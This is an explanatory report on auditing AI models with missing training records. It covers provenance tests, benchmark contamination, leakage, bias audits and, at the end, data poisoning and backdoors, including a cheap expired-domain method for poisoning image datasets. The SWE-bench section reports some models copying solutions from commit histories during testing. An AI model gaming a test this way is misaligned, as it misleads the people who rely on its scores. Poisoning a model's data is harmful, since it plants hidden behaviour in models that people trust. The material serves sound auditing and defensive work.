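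The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Llama 2 and correctly identified the 69 pairs that were related. One of the models had started from Llama 2 and been trained on another 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2 70B.

Someone could try to hide a model's origin by shuffling its units, which needn't change its output. Zhu and colleagues have another test that lines up the units before comparing the models. It also works on models of different designs, and it identified which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The test's false-positive rate isn't mathematically guaranteed, but the test reliably separated related from unrelated models in their experiments.

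Neither version detects a model that learned from another model's output, so both would treat Phi-2 and GPT-3.5 as independent.

If the suspected copy runs only on a company's servers, nobody outside can compare its parameters. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, need only the probabilities it assigns to text, which they can estimate from its answers if necessary. They rely on the fact that models remember text from late in training better than text from early on. Given the order in which the ancestor processed its training examples, they calculate a rank correlation:

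*ρ(log p(xᵢ), tᵢ)*

Here *p(xᵢ)* is the probability that the suspected copy assigns to example *i*, and *tᵢ* is the example's position in the ancestor's training. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should not tend to assign higher probabilities to later examples, even if it trained on exactly the same texts. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

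A tester can test a piece of text without access to the model that wrote it. The test needs a few hundred tokens if the tester can repeat the last part of the ancestor model's training with the data in a different order, or several hundred thousand without any retraining.

Like the publisher's random number, these tests avoid the false-positive problem because they rely on a random choice made before or during training. They work only if a record of that choice survives. A model's parameters store the order of its units, so Zhu and colleagues can use that order even if the developer has lost every other file. The order of the training data is stored in a log, which a developer could also use to prove what it trained on. If the log is gone, Kuditipudi and colleagues' test can't trace anything back to that model.

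For a model like Plover, an auditor should therefore first look for a documented ancestor, since finding one would lead to actual records. The table shows what each method can add.

| Method | Question it answers | Kind of evidence | Blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokenizer analysis | What mix of languages, code and sources did the tokenizer's text have? | Numerical estimate, often precise | The model's own data may differ, and developers reuse tokenizers |
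| Membership inference on one text | Was this text in the training data? | Weak statistical signal | Unknown false-positive rate without comparable unseen texts |
| Membership inference on many texts | Was this collection in the training data? | Stronger statistical signal | Mistakes differences in age or style for signs of training |
| Extraction | Has the model memorised this passage? | Near-conclusive if the match is long and distinctive | Can't identify the copy used; a failure shows little |
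| Search using parameters | What data could have produced this fine-tuning? | Plausible substitutes | Doesn't cover the main round of training; the real texts may be quite different |
| Comparison of parameters | Did one model start from the other? | Very strong statistical evidence | Misses models trained on another model's output |
| Correlation with training order | Does this hosted model or text come from a known model? | Very strong statistical evidence when it succeeds | Needs the ancestor's data in its original order |

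## Benchmark contamination and lost validation splits

A developer that has lost its training record may be unable to show that an older model's test scores measure ability rather than memory. A web crawl may have contaminated the training data by collecting a public benchmark's questions and answers. If the developer made its own test set, there may no longer be any way to tell which examples were in it.

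Suppose Plover's company fine-tuned the model to sort customer complaints. It had 10,000 labelled complaints, trained Plover on 9,000 of them and reported 85% accuracy on the other 1,000. The complaints survive, but the company kept neither the list of test items nor the random seed that would regenerate it. An auditor who draws 1,000 complaints from the pool will get about 900 that Plover trained on. If Plover sorts 99% of its training examples correctly, the auditor's result will be

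*0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 85% = 97.6%*

Plover would look better than the company claimed, and the original 85% would still be unconfirmed. Another team could later build a benchmark from the same pool and make the same mistake without knowing it.

Finding a public benchmark's test question in the training data doesn't show how much its presence raised the model's score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect with invented programming tasks. Each task offered four values to choose from, and the correct one depended on a private list, so a model that hadn't trained on the list could only guess. Singh trained pairs of adapters, small add-ons to a model's parameters, for two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. One adapter in each pair learned the answers to half the tasks and the other learned the rest, so Singh could compare accuracy on the same task with and without exposure.

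Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from about 25%. Rewording the tasks made little difference to the gain, and changing their structure still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points.

Subtracting these figures from an old score would not reliably correct it for contamination. Each answer appeared 64 times in an adapter's training data and, unlike the answer to an ordinary maths question, could not be worked out by reasoning. The effect also varied by model and task. On database tasks it was more than three times as large for Gemma as for Mistral, while on Python tasks it was larger for Mistral.

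### The ordering test

Benchmark creators usually publish their questions in a file, in a fixed order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) uses that order to detect contamination. If the order is arbitrary and a model never trained on the file, the model would assign the published order a higher probability than another order only by chance. A model that did train on the file may have learned which question follows which.

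The tester joins all the items into one long text in their published order and records the log probability the model assigns to it. The tester then shuffles the items *m* times and does the same for each shuffled version. The p-value is

*p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)*

where *k* is the number of shuffled versions that got a higher probability than the published order. With 99 shuffles there are 100 orders in all, and for a model that never saw the file, the published one has a 1% chance of ranking first. If it does rank first, *k* is 0 and *p* is 0.01. If four shuffled versions beat it, *p* is 0.05, and if 40 do, *p* is 0.41, which is no evidence of contamination.

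With *m* shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/(*m* + 1), so a p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 shuffles, each requiring the model to process the whole test set. Oren and colleagues therefore offer a faster version. They cut the file into about 50 groups of neighbouring items and shuffle only within each group. For each group, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. They then use a standard t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

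To measure the contamination test's sensitivity, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and hid ten test sets in it. The contamination test missed all three sets that appeared once and caught all seven that appeared at least ten times. A further experiment suggested that about four copies were enough for reliable detection. A developer that removed duplicates well could therefore have trained on a benchmark without this test detecting it.

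The researchers also ran the test on four well-known open models. Excluding MMLU, a large multi-subject benchmark they handled separately, the only striking result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. With 28 such comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time, and Oren and colleagues advise caution.

The test can detect only one kind of contamination, a copy of the file in its original order. It misses paraphrases, translations, shuffled copies and single questions posted on a forum. It also requires the probabilities the model assigns to text, which outsiders often can't get for a hosted model.

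The test can also produce false positives. If a benchmark's creators sorted the questions by topic, almost any model would assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of MMLU's test files have a meaningful order. As a check, they ran the test on BioMedLM, which couldn't have seen the benchmarks because it was trained only on biomedical papers. The guarantee against false positives depends on how the benchmark's creators ordered the questions, and they may not have recorded that either.

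### Detection work since 2025

Newer detectors don't need the original order, but they are often wrong on real benchmarks. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of them on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct.

The table covers two experiments on models whose developers had published their training data. One tested whether detectors could distinguish the training part of the Pile from its test part, using Pythia models. The other tested whether they could identify which benchmark splits the Allen Institute had used to train OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3.

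| Detector | Method | Correct on the Pile | Correct on OLMo 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM Dataset Inference | Combines membership-inference scores for the suspect set and compares them with scores for an unseen set | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Does much the same, but generates an artificial unseen set | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 |
| CoDeC | Checks whether showing the model another item from the set lowers its confidence | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 |

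The detector got 13 out of 15 right, just one more than it would have by always answering "no", because the Allen Institute had trained on only one of the benchmark splits involved.

LLM Dataset Inference did well on the Pile because the Pile's makers had split it at random. Zarzecki and colleagues tested it on OLMo 2, using each benchmark's test questions as the unseen set for judging that benchmark's training questions. It flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks as training data at every model size, although the Allen Institute had used only those of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They think it was probably picking up differences in difficulty or style between the training and test questions. In every medical model they tried, it missed the training questions from a medical licensing benchmark.

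The most accurate detector on the Pile needs unseen examples from the same source as those suspected of being in the training data, and a developer that has lost its validation split may not have any.

Later training can also hide the evidence. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten detectors on models that had trained on benchmark questions, and concluded that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, conceals earlier contamination. Reinforcement learning can also introduce new contamination. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test whether detectors catch this, by mixing half the questions from two maths competitions into the training data.

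When a detector finds no contamination, the auditor should report which detector they used and what access they had. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends the same and warns against treating such a result as evidence that the training data is clean.

### New questions for old models

A question written after a model's training ended can't have been in the training data, although a similar older question may have been. Evaluators can therefore use new questions to test a model even if they have no records of its training.

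Suppose a model answers 85% of 1,000 old questions correctly and 78% of 1,000 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

*√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000) ≈ 0.017*

or about 1.7 points. The gap of 7 points is four times that, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.6 to 10.4 points. Chance is a very unlikely explanation. If memorised questions were the only cause, the model would have to know about a third of the old answers by heart, since 78% plus a third of the remaining 22% is about 85%.

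But the new questions may be harder. To find out, the tester can run both sets on a model that finished training before the old questions existed. If that model answers 60% of the old questions correctly and 55% of the new ones, the new set seems to be about 5 points harder, and only 2 points of the original gap remain unexplained. The second comparison has its own standard error of 2.2 points, which brings the combined standard error to about 2.8, so the remaining 2 points could easily be chance.

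GSM1k is the best-known fresh test of this kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI had people write new problems to match GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021. The writers looked at three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps and wrote new ones that took the same number, without help from a language model. The team began with 2,108 problems and kept 1,205 after dropping those that a second person answered differently, those that failed a quality audit, and some more to match the size of GSM8K's answers.

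Several checks suggested that the new problems closely matched those in GSM8K. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models with no GSM8K problems in their training data did about equally well on both sets.

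The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k at almost every size. Phi-2 dropped about 6 points, roughly three times the standard error, though it still solved over half of the new problems. Microsoft's late summary for Phi-2 would not have helped anyone predict the drop.

The leading models of 2024 showed little or no gap. Their training data may have been cleaner, but the researchers think it's more likely that capable models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one of its models.

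The ordering test had found no sign of GSM8K in Mistral 7B, with a p-value of 0.51. The two results are compatible, because a score can be inflated without a copy of the test file in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training problems similar to GSM8K's, or chosen the final version of a model by its GSM8K score. Test problems can also be in the training data without inflating the score. The developers of the Llemma models found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, but the models did about as well on the new questions as on GSM8K. A fresh test therefore measures how much a score is inflated without identifying the cause.

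Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard in *Benchmark Inflation* for what they call a *retro-holdout*, a held-out set written after the public one. They accept the new set only if none of four tests finds a significant difference between it and the public set. Their first retro-holdout was for the misconceptions category of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong.

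| Check | Result | If the two sets match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty for three models that predate the benchmark | 1.2 to 3.3 points apart | No difference |
| A classifier labels each question as old or new | 53.7% correct | 50% |
| People pick the new question out of three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |
| Average similarity between questions, in two permutation tests | p-values of 0.067 and 0.935 | p-values usually above 0.05 |

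Some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-4 lost 11 points and GPT-3.5 lost 13, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found little sign of contamination in the leading models. One possible reason for the difference is that a strong model can work out the answer to a maths problem but has to recall a fact.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the two sets are equally hard. For two of the three older models, the difficulty comparison had a margin of error of more than 7 points. An undetected difference in difficulty might explain a gap of 5 points, but it would not easily explain a gap of 16. GSM1k does less well by the same standard. When Haimes and colleagues checked the 50 problems then public, their classifier could tell them from GSM8K problems slightly better than chance.

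Researchers couldn't match all of TruthfulQA. Its creators had built part of it by discarding questions that a particular version of GPT-3 answered correctly. A fair copy would have required the same filter, but that version is no longer available. Old models are also needed to compare difficulty, and weak ones measure it poorly because they can do equally badly on questions of different difficulty, as a primary-school pupil would on secondary-school and university maths.

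*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that rewording an old benchmark, though less work than writing a new one, tends to make it less useful and changes its difficulty. The paper proposes that creators release benchmarks in a form that models can't learn from. This would help with future models, but not with any that have already trained on the existing files.

Once a new test's questions are online, new models may learn them in training, but the test remains valid for older models whose parameters no longer change. Haimes and colleagues guarantee that their questions are unseen only for models whose training data ends before January 2024, when some of the questions went online. Most of those are models whose records are likely to be missing.

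### SWE-bench Verified

Fresh tests became more urgent in February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, a model gets a description of a real bug and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI had published this version of SWE-bench in August 2024, after experts checked every task.

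OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision. The first is that many of the hidden tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or at least 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If an uncontaminated model failed all 82 tasks, it could score at most about 84%. By the time of OpenAI's report, the best models had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

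The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three could recall at least some of the material. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of the task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from another fix, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a third task and its solution from the task's ID alone.

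The flawed tests also gave a bigger advantage to models that had already seen the answers. One task could be passed only by using a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and roughly which software release had introduced it. This task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

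This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the solutions, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. The evidence also doesn't show that anyone trained on the benchmark itself. The fixes are in the projects' public code, so an ordinary crawl of open-source software would include them, and a developer could delete every copy of SWE-bench Verified from its training data without removing the answers.

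OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

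That kind of cheating happens during the test, so even a complete training record wouldn't reveal it. Epoch AI prevents it by deleting the later history from each project before a model starts work. An auditor who finds an old coding score would need to know how the developer set up the test as well as what was in the training data.

### Leakage in science and medicine

Contamination is one form of *data leakage*, a term researchers in other fields use for any flaw that gives a model information during training that it wouldn't have in real use. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed fields that use machine learning and found leakage in 17 of them, affecting 294 papers. They sort leakage into eight types and propose a "model info sheet" that researchers can use to check for each one.

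Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies that predict civil wars. Complex machine-learning models had seemed far better at this than logistic regression, an older and simpler method. Once the two researchers corrected the studies' errors, the complex models offered no meaningful improvement. They could make these corrections because they were able to redo the analysis, which isn't possible when the data or the split has been lost.

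Medical datasets are especially prone to leakage because they often contain many images of each patient. If each brain scan consists of ten slices and a researcher randomly assigns 20% of all slices to the test set, almost every test slice will have another slice from the same patient in the training set. A model can then learn to recognise the patient, or the quirks of the scanner that day, instead of the disease.

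*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, describes an experiment by Yagis and colleagues that shows how much leakage can inflate accuracy. On the same brain-scan dataset, accuracy was 94% when they split the data by slice, but 66% when they kept all of a patient's slices on one side of the split. A hospital that bought the system because of the first figure would get more than five times as many wrong diagnoses as it expected.

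Without a record of the split, a reader can't tell which kind of figure a paper reports. *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis*, a survey of published studies, notes that most don't explicitly report a split by patient. Naming a public dataset may not identify the split either. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification of OCT images* compares two versions of a popular set of eye scans. In one, 92% of the test set overlapped with the training set, and in the other, none did. If a developer recorded the dataset's name but not its version, an auditor couldn't tell whether the test was sound.

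Dataset files sometimes preserve information that the documentation left out. A common malaria dataset has 27,558 images of blood cells from about 200 patients' slides, and researchers usually split it by cell. But every filename includes the slide's identifier, as *MalariaNet* points out, so anyone with the files can split the data properly, by slide, and retrain.

Retraining is practical for a small medical model but not for a large language model. Retraining shows how well the method works, but the product already in use has different parameters and may have been trained on data from patients in the new test set. To measure that product's accuracy, a hospital needs to test it on patients whose data the developer couldn't have used, such as those the hospital scanned after the product's release.

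### Old claims and new scores

A good new test can largely make up for a lost validation split when someone is deciding whether to use a model today. A hospital, for example, mainly needs to know how often a system will be right about its own patients, and a trial on enough recent patients can show this even if the developer has lost every file.

A new test is less useful for judging the developer's past claims. If Plover sorts 78% of this year's complaints correctly, the company may have inflated its original 85%, but customers may be complaining about different things now, or the company may have marked doubtful answers more generously in 2021. The company has lost the original test items and Plover's answers to them, which would help to separate these explanations.

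A new score close to 85% would be more informative, because a model whose original score was badly inflated would be unlikely to match it on unseen complaints of the same difficulty. A fresh test can therefore support an old claim more firmly than it can refute one, but it can't show that the company tested the model properly at the time.

Past claims matter when people have acted on them. Suppose a buyer chose Plover because its reported score was 3 points higher than a competitor's. Testing both models on the same new complaints would show which is better now, but not whether the buyer had good evidence at the time.

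Even the new comparison may be impossible for hosted models. For example, unless OpenAI gives outsiders access to the retired June 2023 version of GPT-4, outsiders can't test it on new questions and will have to trust its published scores.

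## Auditing bias without the training data

An employer that screens job applicants with an older model might ask whether the model treats groups of people differently, why, and what would fix it. An auditor can often answer the first question without training records by giving the model matched inputs and comparing its answers. Losing the record of the train/test split matters less here than in a contamination audit because the auditor can invent the applicants. Explaining a difference is harder and usually requires knowing where the training data came from, who labelled it and what the filters removed. Fixing the model may require changing that data and retraining.

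### Made-up applicants

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted a method economists use to test employers. They took 6,006 real US job postings, mostly for junior jobs, and created four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers then asked fourteen models whether each candidate should get a phone interview, with "yes" or "no" as the possible answers.

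GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it chose the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain it, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs with different answers:

*(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186*

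Here *b* and *c* are the two counts. If names made no difference, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a result above that.

The table shows the gaps for six of the models, in percentage points. A plus sign means the model favoured White names or men.

| Model | White minus Black names | Men minus women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
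| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

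Gao and colleagues couldn't establish why the direction changed. They suggest that developers altered post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main round of training. Their results fit this explanation but would also fit a change in web sources or filters. Newer models may also recognise the test, because its names come from lists in well-known published experiments. Someone with the training data could search it for those experiments, and the test could be run on a version of the model from before post-training by anyone who has its parameters.

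An audit's result also depends on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 anonymised résumés, each in twelve versions covering two genders and six ethnic groups. The models did this in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. An auditor who looked only at interview decisions, where most recent models favour women, would miss this gap.

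The male and female versions differed in wording as well as names. For example, a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". Keita and colleagues therefore varied identity and wording separately on 300 of the résumés, using four of the models. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in four of the eight combinations of model and role, whereas stereotypically male wording raised it in all eight. Where identity had a detectable effect, it explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Behavioural tests can find which part of a résumé changes a model's answer, but not which part of the training data caused that response.

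### The German Credit dataset

Auditors who test a model on invented applicants know which group each applicant belongs to. To test it on real people, they need accurate information about each person, and a dataset's documentation can contain errors in that information.

The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and records whether each repaid as agreed. Fabris and colleagues found that 35 of the articles they surveyed used it, which made it the third most popular dataset in fairness research. One column combines sex and marital status. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the standard download page, lists one code for single men and another for women who are divorced, separated or married. Researchers therefore assumed they could work out each borrower's sex.

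In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping checked the codes against another copy of the data, from the University of Munich, and several German-language sources. She found that single men and non-single women share a code, so nobody can recover sex from the column. She also found that the codes for foreign workers were reversed. The old documentation implied that fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German, which is unlikely for a German bank. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) is a corrected release based on her work.

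Researchers continued to use sex as a *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which a model should not discriminate, after the correction. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that every study of German Credit it covered did so. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still sorts the old codes into male and female. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (November 2026) compares "Male Single" with "Female / Non-Single", although single men share a code with non-single women. The 1994 download page still had the wrong codes in August 2026.

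*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) contains a mistaken finding that looks precise. It counts 690 men and 310 women, and describes the women as disadvantaged because 35.2% of them are high-risk borrowers. The dataset has 300 bad loans, so the rate for the 690 people counted as men is about 27.7%. But the 310 "women" are almost certainly the borrowers with the shared code, and an unknown number of them are single men. If half were men, and 78 of those 155 men failed to repay as agreed, only 31 of the 155 women (20%) would have failed, making the women safer borrowers than the other 690 people.

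A researcher who only wants to compare two algorithms can reasonably argue that any two groups with different repayment rates will work, but that argument doesn't justify conclusions about women.

In this case a wrong record was worse than a missing one. If the column had been unlabelled, researchers would have had to use another attribute, such as age, or find another dataset. The error is also hard to correct because other sites have copies of the dataset. *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, for example, used a preprocessed version from Kaggle. Anyone reconstructing a datasheet should therefore leave a code unexplained if they can only guess its meaning.

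### Using sensitive data to test for bias

An auditor who has accurate labels may still not be allowed to use them. To check whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the auditor needs to know the applicants' ethnicity. EU data-protection law treats ethnicity as a *special category* of personal data, along with health, religion and sexual orientation, and bans its use unless an exception applies. The ban does not cover sex or age.

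The original AI Act contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments moved it to a new Article 4a, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as to providers and users of other AI systems and models. For these newly included organisations, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. In every case the use must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

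- It can't do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It doesn't transfer the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data wouldn't do.

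Under the condition on synthetic data, an employer may have to explain why made-up applicants aren't enough. One good reason is that made-up applicants can't show whether the tool predicts job performance less accurately for real members of a minority.

The condition on other parties could prevent an independent audit, unless the law treats an auditor working under contract as part of the organisation. The deletion requirement protects applicants, but it also prevents later auditors from repeating the test. An organisation should therefore keep the test script, the totals for each group and the results, if the groups are large enough that individuals can't be identified.

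Article 4a allows testing but doesn't require the newly included organisations to do any. It also doesn't provide the data, so an employer that never asked applicants about their ethnicity would still have to ask. It's also unclear whether the article applies to older high-risk systems, because their exemption from the Act's duties could be read as excluding them from its permissions too.

### What filters remove

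A test may show that a model favours one group, but the cause could be its sources, its filters or the people who rated its answers. Researchers can examine a filter separately if the developer published enough detail to rebuild it.

OpenAI did so for GPT-3. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter, which gives higher scores to pages that resemble books, Wikipedia and popular web articles. They had to use public substitutes for OpenAI's own books and web articles. They then ran the filter on articles from American high-school newspapers and compared each school's average score with census data on its area.

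On a scale from 0 to 1, articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With the other factors held constant, articles from a school in an entirely rural county scored about 0.07 lower than those from a school in an entirely urban county. Doubling local house prices added only 0.01. An article's subject mattered much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 0.35 higher than those about food.

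Small differences in score can have a large effect because GPT-3's filter kept a page with probability (2 − *s*)⁻⁹, where *s* is the score:

| Invented example | Score | Chance that the filter keeps it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food article from a rural school | 0.23 | 0.59% |
| Food article from an urban school | 0.30 | 0.84% |
| Election article from an urban school | 0.65 | 6.7% |

The urban food article is over 40% more likely to survive than the rural one, and the election article is eight times as likely to survive as the urban food article.

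Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the filter's scores for reliable and unreliable news sites, which weakens the defence that its preferences improved accuracy. The study is good evidence that the filter favoured some communities' writing, though the school and area characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools. It doesn't show how much this preference changed GPT-3's behaviour.

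Newer filters may have similar biases. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared how 16 filters scored web pages in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. However, the researchers picked the pages with an unreliable automatic classifier. When three native speakers checked pages from C4 that it had labelled as African American Language with at least 90% confidence, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a filter may be right to remove, so the result is weaker evidence of dialect bias than "13 out of 16" suggests.

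*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. The blocklist used for C4 flagged 76.8% of sentences with transgender mentions and 48.5% of those with cisgender mentions. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. These rates are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of sentences with transgender mentions (3.5%) than of those with cisgender mentions (5.7%). An auditor therefore needs to know which filter a developer used, since "we removed toxic text" could describe either list.

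Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which automated systems disagreed, so this isn't an estimate of how often filters are wrong across the web.

Image filters have also removed data about some groups more than others. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that a filter based on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches its caption, disproportionately excluded data related to LGBTQ+ people, women and non-Western regions. *FineVision* (2025) cites research which found that keeping only English captions made a model worse for poorer groups but raised its scores on Western-centric benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the harm.

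### Whether the cause matters

For some decisions, auditors need only measure outcomes, not examine the training data. A rejected applicant loses the job whatever the cause, and an employer can stop using a biased tool as soon as a test exposes the bias. Even a complete training record wouldn't prove that a tool was fair. Some fixes also work without knowing the cause. Removing names, titles and pronouns from résumés would probably reduce the salary gap that Keita and colleagues found, although the gendered wording would remain.

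The cause matters more when a developer wants to retrain. If a bias comes from post-training, collecting more varied web pages may not remove it. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of safety filters for image generators, tests one possible cause by training filters on different mixes of Standard American English and other dialects while keeping the total amount of data the same. If a more balanced mix reduces the errors on dialects, the original imbalance was at least partly to blame; if not, the filter's design becomes a more likely cause. An auditor who has only the finished filter can measure its errors but can't run this experiment.

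The cause of a bias can also affect who is liable. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. US law allows some discrimination claims based on effects alone, so plaintiffs don't always need to prove what caused the bias. But if a vendor builds its tool on another company's model, the companies may blame each other, and the training records could help show whether the model was already biased when the vendor received it.

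The best reason to look for the causes of bias is that a tool may be used on people no audit covered. Gao and colleagues tested Black and White American names, so a Polish employer can learn little from their results about how a model would treat Ukrainian or Roma applicants. The employer could commission a new test for those groups. With the training record, an auditor could also identify other groups whose writing was scarce or heavily filtered, and test how the model treats them before the employer uses the tool.

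## Backdoors in models of unknown origin

Auditors can partly make up for a lost record of the training data with new test questions or invented job applicants, because they know what kind of failure to look for. But when they check for backdoors, they usually know neither the hidden behaviour nor the trigger that sets it off.

*Poisoning* means deliberately altering a model's training data to change how the model behaves. The change may show up in every answer, for instance as a political slant. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, an ordinary phrase or a topic. An outsider can plant a backdoor by poisoning web pages that an honest developer later collects. A dishonest developer can also add one during training, and a record of the data helps much less in that case.

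### How outsiders can reach the training data

In a dataset of links such as LAION-5B, a picture can change after the dataset's makers have checked it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) counted the pictures hosted on expired web domains, where anyone could buy the domain and replace them. For $60, an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 pictures, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they studied. Earlier poisoning experiments had often needed only 0.01% of the data, although those attackers could change the captions as well as the pictures.

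Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone was already buying expired domains to tamper with training images. They also found that older image lists were easier to tamper with, because more of their domains had expired. The risk to an older model therefore depends on when its developer downloaded the images. A developer that used a 2021 list in 2021 was less exposed than one that used the same list three years later, and an auditor can't tell the two apart if the download logs are gone.

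The main defence is for a dataset's maintainers to publish a fingerprint of each file, so that anyone downloading a picture can reject it if it has changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. The check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing, and it doesn't protect models whose developers never ran it.

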